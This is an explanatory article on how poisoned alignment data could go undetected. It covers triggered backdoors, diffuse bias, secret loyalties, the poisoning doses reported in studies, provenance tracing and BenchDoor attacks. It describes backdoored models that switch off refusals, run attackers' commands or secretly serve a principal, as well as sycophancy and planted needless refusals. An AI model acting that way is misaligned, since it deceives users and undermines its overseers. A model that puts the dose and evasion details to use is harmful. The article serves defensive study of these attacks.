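# Why poisoned alignment data would probably go unnoticed

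## What alignment data is and how it can be poisoned

Alignment data are the sample answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and user ratings that developers use to teach a language model how to behave. A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Most of its knowledge comes from an enormous quantity of ordinary text, but its behaviour towards users comes largely from the much smaller set of alignment data. Anyone who can alter the alignment data can therefore change how the model behaves. Poisoning means altering the data deliberately so that the trained model gains a behaviour its developer did not intend. Researchers have demonstrated it many times in experiments, but nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate case in the alignment data of a deployed language model.

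### From pretrained model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a huge text collection through the network and slightly adjusts its weights, the learned numbers inside it, to make its guesses at the next word less wrong. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". A model that has only been pretrained contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

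Instruction tuning deals with this awkwardness by training the model further on instruction data, which consists of prompts paired with answers to imitate. The model still learns by predicting the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that later work builds on. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts.

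Good answers are slow to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers they like better. That judgement is the second kind of alignment data, preference data: pairs of answers with a label on the better one. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank answers to about 33,000 prompts, then used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

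P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the score. Each answer has an even chance of winning if the scores are equal, and answer A has about an 88% chance if its score is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make these predicted chances fit the labels as closely as possible.

The scores then drive reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned model. In the 2022 work, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors' preferences influenced the assistant's answers only through the reward model, so a fault in the reward model would have affected those answers too.

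A shorter route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can supply the score itself:

score(answer) = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model)

The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, and β sets how tightly training holds to it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap between the score of the preferred answer and that of the rejected one, pair by pair. It also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A deliberately reversed label tends to be exactly such a pair once the model has picked up the general pattern from honest ones, so it should push harder than the average honest label. (That last step is an inference from the formula; Rafailov and colleagues did not study poisoning.)

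Developers now combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly published family of models trained with instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Alignment training takes little compute compared with pretraining. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the figures for the largest models in the 2022 work: 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total arithmetic) for pretraining, 4.9 for instruction tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. The two later stages together used less than 2% as much as pretraining. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of an untuned one with 175 billion. Developers use alignment data because this small amount of extra training has such a large effect, which would also appeal to a saboteur.

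### Who supplies it

Contractors write and rank answers, as the 40 people at OpenAI did after passing a screening test. Crowd workers also choose between answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes hiring them through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Other data comes from conversations collected from the public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of training data for Olmo 3, in which 302,406 of roughly 2.1 million instruction examples come from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with a chatbot. Users also supply ratings, and according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company may train on a chat when its user presses a thumbs button or otherwise agrees to share it.

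Other models supply a growing part of alignment data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three earlier GPT models as sources of synthetic data. It also lists internal and third-party models, without naming them, that may write examples for instruction following and safety. In Olmo 3's DPO data, a fixed heuristic chose the preferred response in 125,000 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000.

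An attacker could poison the data through any of these suppliers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that an adversary could infiltrate the outside contractors who gather fine-tuning data. The developer may also have trouble tracing the data back to its source. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) observe in *POISONBENCH* that a model's owner usually lacks the full provenance of its preference data, which is the record of who or what produced each training example and what happened to it afterwards.

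### Poisoning, from record to behaviour

Some invented examples, all harmless, show how a planted behaviour travels.

In a plain case of poisoning, a contractor who writes sample answers for a cooking assistant slips in forty records that give nine minutes as the boiling time for an egg with a soft yolk. After training on them, the assistant gives users who want a soft-boiled egg instructions that produce a firm one. A careless contractor who believed nine minutes was correct would have produced the same records and the same assistant. Poisoning differs from error only in intent, which need not show in the records or the weights.

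A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular word, phrase or situation, called the trigger. Suppose an annotator prefers the rhyming answer whenever a prompt contains the word "marmalade", and judges every other pair of answers honestly. The trained assistant would answer a request for a marmalade recipe in couplets, but answer other prompts in prose.

"Marmalade" is a fixed trigger, which is an exact string, whereas a contextual trigger is a kind of situation. If the annotator rewards rhyme whenever the user seems to be planning a picnic, the model will answer "what should I pack for lunch by the river?" in couplets, even though no single word in the question is the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes recent attacks of this type, triggered by a scenario or a concept.

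Fu and colleagues tested a commercial version of the marmalade case. They poisoned preference data so that models would name a chosen brand or political subject when a trigger appeared, then compared these models with ones they had trained on clean data. In one model with 14 billion weights, the trigger raised the rate of Starbucks mentions by 97.5 percentage points. Without the trigger, the rate changed by less than half a point. Across the 22 models, behaviour without the trigger generally stayed within two points of normal. The trigger's effect varied much more. Averaged over the four targets, the rise in mentions ranged from under 1 point to about 82 across models. Most experimenters report a simpler figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears when it is meant to.

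*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests an attack through the reward model, in which a malicious annotator mislabels data so that a secret word switches off a model's refusals. The poisoned reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary prompts even with a tenth of the training data altered, so a conventional accuracy test would not have caught them. Rando and Tramèr found it "surprisingly hard" to get the backdoor into the finished assistant, which took considerably more mislabelled data. An annotator can mislabel the answers they are shown but doesn't control what the assistant writes later, during reinforcement learning, when the reward model scores its answers.

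Diffuse bias is a planted preference that slightly shifts many answers and needs no trigger. For example, when two travel answers are about equally good, a few raters who like trains might pick the one more favorable to trains. Each label is defensible. The reward model would learn to score such answers slightly higher, and the assistant might end up recommending the train in 58 of every 100 cases instead of 50. No user would receive a wrong answer. To find the bias, someone would have to think of counting how often the assistant recommends trains.

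Models do pick up leanings this way by accident. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Pairs from the heuristic raised the rate more than pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

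A larger accident reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among several changes that may have combined to cause it. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. People noticed this leaning within a weekend, but the one in the trains example is too weak to be noticed that quickly.

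Researchers call a planted tendency a secret loyalty when it serves a particular person or organisation and is undisclosed. They call the beneficiary the principal. The loyalty can appear only in response to a trigger, or it can slightly affect the model's behaviour everywhere.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

A check on data or on a model can miss poisoning that is present or flag poisoning that isn't. Suppose a developer tries one check on 300 models and already knows which of them are poisoned (the counts are invented).

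| Condition of the model | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Diffuse bias | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Clean | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the chance that a check catches a given kind of poisoning when it is present. For the backdoors, it is 60%. The false positive rate is the chance of an alarm on something clean, here 5%. If this check raises no alarm, that is some evidence against a fixed-trigger backdoor, though it also missed 40 of the 100 backdoored models. It is no evidence about diffuse bias, because the check flags biased models exactly as often as clean ones. A claim that a model "passed" therefore means little until somebody specifies which kind of poisoning the check can catch, and how often.

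A developer could make the check more sensitive, but it would then raise more false alarms. A data filter with a false positive rate of just 1%, run over 2.1 million clean instruction examples like those in the Olmo 3 recipe, would flag 21,000 of them, and someone would have to read those or throw them away.

### What the silence could mean

The absence of any confirmed case has three possible explanations. Nobody may have tried. People may have tried and failed, either because a filter removed their records or because the model didn't learn the behaviour, as with the models that barely changed in Fu and colleagues' trials. Or somebody may have succeeded without anyone noticing. The third possibility is hard to dismiss because a backdoored model shows the behaviour only under rare conditions, which ordinary evaluation can miss.

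All three look the same from outside. The absence of reported poisonings is stronger evidence that none occurred if the checks were likely to catch one. Coverage is the chance that the checks, taken together, would catch a poisoning, averaged over the plausible kinds of attack. Anyone judging whether a particular model is clean needs at least a rough estimate of coverage.

The following sections cover the checks in the order in which a developer could catch a poisoning. Before training, the developer can trace where each record came from and screen its contents. After training, black-box checks examine only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box checks also examine its weights and internal activity. One white-box method, trigger inversion, searches for an unknown trigger by finding inputs that change the model's behaviour suspiciously. Auditors can measure their own miss rate with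 planted tests, in which one team hides a known fault to see whether the checks, or a second team, can find it. After release, the developer can also examine records of the model's use. All of these checks depend on an earlier choice about what to look for. For example, a search for words like "marmalade" will not detect a fondness for trains.

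## Deciding which kinds of poisoning to look for

Before testing whether a check works, a developer must name the attack it should catch. The marmalade backdoor, the picnic backdoor and the fondness for trains would each leave different evidence and require a different amount of poison to plant. That amount, the dose, determines how faint a signal the check must detect.

### Four kinds of attack on two axes

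Those three examples represent three kinds of attack: the fixed trigger, the contextual trigger and the diffuse bias. The fourth kind is the secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) lists hostile governments and executives at AI companies among the principals a secretly loyal model might serve.

Suppose an assistant secretly serves a ferry company. It might recommend the ferry to one user, tone down another user's letter of complaint, and leave a rival's cheaper fare out of a comparison. Nobody would have to write a training example about complaint letters, because the model would choose whatever action helped the company.

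Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two axes, which the research group Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth is how wide a range of conditions can set off the planted behaviour. At the narrow end the attacker picks a trigger, and at the broad end the model continuously assesses whether to act. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one action fixed in advance to anything it judges useful. The axes also suit other kinds of poisoning, although placing diffuse bias in this table extends the original scheme.

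| Kind | When the behaviour appears | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | After one exact string | One set thing | Rhymes after "marmalade" |
| Contextual trigger | In one kind of situation | Usually one set thing | Rhymes for anyone planning a picnic |
| Diffuse bias | In any answer on the subject | Leans slightly one way | Recommends the train 58 times in 100 |
| Secret loyalty | Anywhere from a password to every conversation | Whatever helps the principal | Serves the ferry company |

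These kinds of poisoning overlap in practice. The models in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) favour one politician under narrow conditions, so they are closer to a contextual backdoor than to the ferry example.

### What it took to poison preference data

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned training data so that a secret word switched off a model's refusals. Their dataset held about 42,500 pairs of answers that people had labelled for harmlessness. Mislabelling 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, cut the reward model's accuracy at spotting the harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward model now rated the harmful answer higher more often than not.

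Backdooring the finished assistant took about ten times as much poisoned data. In models with 7 and 13 billion weights, the backdoor emerged only when Rando and Tramèr had mislabelled 5% of the pairs, roughly 2,100. Mislabelling 3% was enough if they ran reinforcement learning over the prompts twice, or if they poisoned only prompts about murder. In the murder case, the backdoor had much less effect on other topics. They suspect that RLHF withstands poisoning because honest annotators often disagree, so the method already has to cope with bad labels. Their set-up helped the attacker, because nobody checked the labels and the poisoned prompts were reused during reinforcement learning.

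DPO ought to be easier to poison than reinforcement learning because it has no separate reward model for a backdoor to pass through. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is. Poisoning DPO took 0.5% of the same dataset, compared with at least 4% for reinforcement learning. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because 0.5% was enough only when the attacker used a model already trained on the clean data to choose which pairs to corrupt. With random pairs, DPO also needed 4–5%. In addition, the reinforcement learning figure comes from Rando and Tramèr's earlier work, not from a matched run.

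In one comparison, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a poisoned Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the rating was 3.42 with 212 chosen poisoned pairs and 3.43 with about 1,700 random ones. An insider who can train on the whole dataset to choose pairs therefore needs to poison only about an eighth as many as a contractor who mislabels whatever appears on the screen.

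Fu and colleagues also used DPO. They poisoned 3% of the preference data for their brand and politics attack. Larger models were not consistently safer, as they were more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family but less vulnerable in Yi 1.5. In a second attack, which poisoned 5% of the data, the trigger made answers worse in one chosen respect. It lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on the scoring model's scale, but honesty by no more than 12.

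An inconspicuous trigger can be much harder to plant than an out-of-place one. At the same 3% poisoning rate, the out-of-place word "SUDO" raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's mentions of Tesla by 97 percentage points, while "please" raised them by 7.

Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For Tesla and a 14-billion-weight Qwen 1.5 model, it was:

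log(share of answers naming Tesla) = 154 × (poisoned share of the data) − 7.36

They take this to mean that even a minimal dose can change behaviour substantially. The formula suggests otherwise. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.7, but a dose of 0.1% raises them by only a sixth, from a starting point of 0.06% of answers. (The fit is also loose. At a 3% dose it predicts Tesla in about 6% of answers, where the main experiment found a rise of 65 points.)

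### Whether the number or the percentage counts

All these doses are percentages, and a small percentage of a big dataset is still a lot of records. If an attacker needs to poison 5% of the preference data, that means 12,500 bad labels among the 250,000 Olmo 3 pairs described earlier. If the attack depends on the absolute number of bad labels, not their percentage, about 2,100 would be enough.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text in some cases and ran each setup three times, training 72 models in total. The poisoned documents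 were meant to teach a simple behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, gave the same pattern. The team tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It did so on more than 80% of prompts once the data contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Their fitted formula for that case is:

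success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. Increasing the dataset a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, adds only about five to the k needed for any given success rate. The constants are rounded and the team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact figure is not very reliable. But the raw results also show a very weak dependence on n.

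*SilentCall* (2026) also reports that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage, this time for a hidden call to outside software. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even in small datasets where nearly half the examples were poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend as the percentage increased.

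Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples, because training twice on a dataset with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than training once on a dataset with 5%, even though the model was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. But the 3% dataset also had fewer distinct poisoned pairs, about 1,300 against 2,100, so either the lower rate or the smaller number of pairs could explain the weaker backdoor. A cleaner test is to keep the poisoned data fixed and add clean data, as Souly and colleagues and *SilentCall* did.

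For instruction data, then, there is much stronger evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples than on their proportion. The question is still open for preference data, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They note that earlier studies had not varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

Even for instruction data, the number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only within one set-up. Poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo took 20 examples at the highest learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and 90 at the lowest. Producing the behaviour in *SilentCall* took roughly ten times more than that.

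### When poisoning gets expensive

Gibberish is about as easy to plant as any behaviour, and Souly and colleagues measured it before any alignment training could remove it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned pretraining text so that an AI agent would run an attacker's command on the user's computer, then trained the agent further on clean instruction data, with DPO and with reinforcement learning.

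The backdoor survived all of this when 0.1% of the text, about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. In a 4-billion-weight model, the trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts when it was a file path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. Both figures overstate how often the trigger works in a single run, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the trigger worked once. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts.

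So developers cannot rely on clean alignment data to remove poison that arrived earlier. Souly and colleagues sharply weakened their German backdoor with 50 to 100 examples that contradicted it by answering German questions in English, but a developer could write such examples only after guessing what the attacker had planted.

The evidence on contextual triggers is mixed. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe program code in words, found that an exact string usually worked better than triggers that varied between examples, given the same amount of poisoned data. In *PoisonForge* (2026), however, Sun, Suri and colleagues needed only ten poisoned examples, which they mixed with 1,000 clean examples of ordinary tasks to fine-tune 12 models. The trigger was a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the poisoned answers included a chosen item, such as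 a year or a place. With the best attack settings for each model, 11 of the 12 put the item into more than 70% of new poems. The average across all models and settings was 38.8%, and the item appeared in under 0.5% of answers on other tasks.

Ten examples is surprisingly few, but the clean data contained no examples of the targeted task, so every example of it in fine-tuning was poisoned. The models also trained on each one up to six times. A dataset with hundreds of clean poems would presumably be harder to poison this way. A check should still allow for attacks that need only a few examples, because any large dataset has some kinds of task with few clean examples.

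Changing a model's behaviour everywhere has required far more poisoned data than changing it only in response to a trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make answers harmful in general, they needed about 25% of the preference data, or roughly 10,600 pairs, even when they chose the pairs carefully. With random pairs, they needed 50%. A slight lean towards trains is a much smaller change and should require less data, but their experiment doesn't show how much less. The accidental sycophancy in Olmo 3 is consistent with needing a lot of data, since the heuristic that contributed most to it had picked the preferred answer in 125,000 pairs. But even a large amount of poisoned data can be inconspicuous. Researchers have trained in a fondness for the United Kingdom using examples from which they had removed every overt mention of it.

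Nobody knows how much poisoned data it would take to give a model a broad secret loyalty. It could take a lot, because the model has to serve the principal in situations that no training example covers. But pretraining already gives a model information about who a famous principal is and what they want, so the poisoned data might only have to train the model to favor them. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* explores another route, in which the model starts with a narrow loyalty and further training widens the range of actions. Until somebody measures the amount of poisoned data needed, it would be rash to count loyalties among the attacks that require a lot of it.

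### When the poison gives itself away

An attacker can also use too much poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, a model trained on more poisoned than clean examples was easy to detect, even for someone who didn't know the trigger. That left the attacker a fairly narrow range of amounts that would work without being noticed.

Planted behaviour can also spread beyond its trigger. Fu and colleagues added the current year to each training prompt, giving it as 2022 or 2023 in clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned ones. The Llama 3 model's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for the poisoned years, and nearly as far for 2026 and 2027, which weren't in the training data. A tester who tried a later date would have found the fault without guessing the exact trigger. Similarly, the file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths that weren't in the poisoned documents.

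This kind of exposure may not last. Souly and colleagues found that one of their backdoored models sometimes reacted to strings that resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining soon removed most of these false reactions, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Poison from early in training may therefore be harder to find than poison from its last week.

### The dose a check must be able to see

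| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen item in poems, by fine-tuning | 10 | 1% | Sun and colleagues |
| German after a fixed trigger, by fine-tuning | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | Souly and colleagues |
| Harmful answers after a fixed trigger, by DPO with chosen pairs | 212 | 0.5% | Pathmanathan and colleagues |
| Hidden software call, by fine-tuning | about 1,000 | varied | *SilentCall* |
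| Harmful answers after a fixed trigger, by RLHF | about 2,100 | 5% | Rando and Tramèr |
| Harmful answers with no trigger, by DPO with chosen pairs | about 10,600 | 25% | Pathmanathan and colleagues |

Fixed triggers with simple behaviours need little poisoned data. Contextual triggers can also need little where unpoisoned examples of the same situation are scarce. General changes without a trigger need a lot, though a slight bias may need much less than the amount in the last row.

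For instruction data, a reasonable standard is that a check can find about 100 poisoned records in a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, which has roughly 2.1 million records. That is a poisoning rate of about 0.005%. At a rate of 1%, the same dataset would contain 21,000 poisoned records, so a good result in a trial at that rate is little evidence that the check would catch the attacks that use the fewest records. For preference data, a check should be able to find a couple of hundred poisoned pairs if an insider could have chosen them, and perhaps ten times that many if the attacker was a contractor who couldn't choose them.

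Spot checks by human readers fall far short of this. If 100 of 2.1 million records are poisoned, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 5% chance of coming across at least one of them. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 63,000, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned record.

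## Tracing where each training example came from

Nobody will routinely read 63,000 examples to find one bad one. A developer who knew where each example came from could closely read those from the least trusted suppliers and discard everything from a supplier found to be dishonest. Provenance records are supposed to make this possible, but the link between an example and its source tends to be lost well before the training run.

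### Two records on their way to a training run

Suppose Rosa, who rates answers for a data-labelling company, sees two replies to a request for a marmalade recipe and marks the rhyming one as better. Her choice becomes a preference label. A scraper also copies a cooking forum post in which someone recommends nine minutes for a soft-boiled egg, and that post becomes a demonstration, a sample answer for the model to imitate.

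A good record of the egg post would include its web address, date and exact text. A good record of Rosa's label would include both answers in full, the instructions she was following, the time she took and a stable identifier for her, such as a pseudonym. But it couldn't show how she decided. The entry would look much the same if she had pasted both answers into a chatbot and copied its choice, or if somebody had paid her to favour rhymes.

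Next, suppose the labelling company asks three people to judge each pair and passes on the majority choice. The developer would want all three votes and each voter's identifier, because the final label alone wouldn't show that one rater disagrees with her colleagues only about marmalade. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on defending AI systems against backdoors and secret loyalties, propose that developers scrutinise data from outside suppliers more closely. They suggest chain-of-custody records that a buyer could audit, but add that somebody still has to work out how a supplier could credibly give such assurances.

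Then a cleaning script runs over everything. It strips the usernames, adverts and replies from the forum page, including a reply that said nine minutes gives you a hard yolk. A careful developer would keep the original text and note which version of the script changed it, which Banerjee and Aarne call transformation logging. If the developer keeps only the cleaned file, that reply is lost, and it was the only evidence against the egg post.

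After that, someone merges the two files into larger datasets, and a model may rewrite the egg post as a polished answer with numbered steps. The entry for the rewritten version should include the original post, the prompt and the exact model that rewrote it. Banerjee and Aarne want the model's name because of an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text picks up the trait anyway. This happens only when both models descend from the same base model, which is common when a company trains a new model on the output of its earlier ones.

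### How much of the trail survives merging

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, traced how public datasets are built from one another. They started with 83 popular text datasets used for post-training. AI agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts behind each one, listed the datasets that had gone into it, and then did the same for those. They found 430 datasets and 971 links between them. Li and colleagues describe these links as largely undocumented, and the information that does exist is scattered and follows no standard format. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that data written from scratch is scarce and that most datasets derive from one another.

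One dataset in the study, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its makers had inherited the questions from datasets they built on. Poisoned records could arrive by the same route, and a developer who vetted only the makers of Caco-1.3M would miss whoever had added them.

Merging datasets can also duplicate poisoned examples. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the data was redundant because it included both a dataset and a larger one that already contained it. A poisoned example in the overlap would go into training twice.

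The 971 links are probably an undercount, because the agents could find a borrowing only if somebody had written it down. They could also invent one, so Li and colleagues had people review the doubtful cases. The study covers public datasets, and the big developers may keep better records of their private data, though outsiders have little way of telling.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published voluntary guidance on what an "ingredient list" for an AI system should contain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, this includes the identity and provenance of the datasets used. That would help with cases like Caco-1.3M, but it wouldn't lead anyone to Rosa, because her label is only one row in one of those datasets.

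### Break-ins at the suppliers

Developers say little about who labels their data. Anthropic, for example, doesn't name the data work platforms through which it hires crowd workers. News coverage is more specific. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

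Nolan was writing because hackers had breached Mercor. They had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and the code stole login credentials. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

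All of this coverage concerns exposed or stolen data. Neither outlet reports that anyone altered a training example, though outside investigators were still working when Nolan's article appeared. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports exposed data, but no altered examples, in a smaller incident in June. Meta stopped recording its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training after it had left the data exposed.

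That is mildly reassuring, but tampering is less likely to come to light than theft. An extortion gang publishes samples of what it took because it wants money. Someone who used the same stolen credentials to change 200 labels would keep quiet about it, and the company would need a reliable edit history to notice.

### Ratings from users

User feedback reaches the developer without passing through a labelling company. Banerjee and Aarne argue, without citing an experiment, that an attacker could exploit this by coaxing a chatbot into giving the answers the attacker wants and repeatedly pressing thumbs-up on them. The flattering GPT-4o update, to which users' clicks may have contributed, is weak evidence that this would work, because those clicks came from many people who weren't coordinating. It doesn't show how much influence one determined person with a few dozen accounts could have.

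NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly by agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends protecting user feedback to the same standard as other training data. For ratings, it is useful to record which ones came from the same account and when that account was opened. Fifty accounts that were opened on the same afternoon and all rated rhyming recipes highly would look odd. A developer who removes account details to protect users' privacy can't spot this pattern, and I don't think there is a clean way to avoid that trade-off.

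### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code, and with a sound hashing method it is practically impossible to construct a second file with the same code. A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

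The NSA and its partners recommend both, and specifically mention data for RLHF. The creator should sign the original version, and anyone who changes it later should sign the change. The developer should keep all this in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, check it at the start of each training run, and abort the run if the check fails. With such a ledger, a company in Mercor's position could quickly find out whether an intruder had changed anything.

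Hashes also stop a cheap attack on scraped data. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If the owner of a listed site lets the domain lapse, anyone can buy it and put different content at that address. The agencies report that gaining enough control to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the image collection COYO-700M. If the people who compiled the list recorded a hash of each item, the replaced content will fail the check.

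A slightly different attack changes the data before anyone calculates the hash, so the hash still matches. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot and leave volunteers no time to reverse the edit. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. When a developer crawls pages directly from the web, there is no earlier trusted version to compare them with.

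Newer guidance from agencies in eight countries, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, says that a hash can check data against its source but cannot reveal changes made before publication. It describes full histories of every change since a dataset's creation as more promising but still in development. Even a complete history cannot show what happened before recording began. Rosa's signature on her label proves that someone with her key chose the rhyming answer and that nobody has altered the choice since, but a dishonest label would carry the same valid signature.

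Certificates have the same weakness. The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data is free of *known* compromised material. A labelling company that has never suspected Rosa could honestly sign such a certificate.

(The eight-country guidance also contains a box stating that adversaries are already poisoning training data. It names no dataset, model or attacker, so it can't count as a confirmed case.)

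### Poison that developers would want

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to get something past the developer unnoticed. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested an attack in which the developer seeks out the poisoned data. Developers compete for high scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and look for training data that raises those scores. In a BenchDoor attack, the poisoned data raises the score and also plants a backdoor.

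Wu and colleagues used two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, and three benchmarks. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the planted behaviour was to pick the first option whenever the options had a certain format. On a tweet sentiment test, it was to label any text about AI negative. On a test of needless refusals, it was to refuse harmless requests about recovering from self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the training examples, or 266 to 1,000 examples.

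They combined these with five assumptions about what the attacker supplies and what the developer does with it, making 30 combinations. The ranges below cover both models and all three benchmarks.

| Attacker supplies | Developer's use of it | Gain in score (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trains on it, tests on an untouched benchmark | 2.3–37.3 | 92–100% |
| Test questions | Trains on them directly | 19.4–53.2 | 87–100% |
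| Test questions | Trains on a model's rewrites of them | 19.2–42.8 | 94–100% |
| Test questions | Trains on rewrites after removing near-copies | 17.5–42.1 | 90–100% |
| Training data and test questions | Trains on the first, tests on the second | 14.8–46.8 | 82–100% |

Developers use decontamination to keep a benchmark fair, by deleting training examples that are near-copies of the test questions. It wasn't designed to find poison. Its failure here is also partly due to the experiment's design, because Wu and colleagues topped the filtered data back up to its original size and poisoning rate. They showed that rewritten examples still carry the backdoor after filtering, but not that filtering leaves the amount of poison unchanged.

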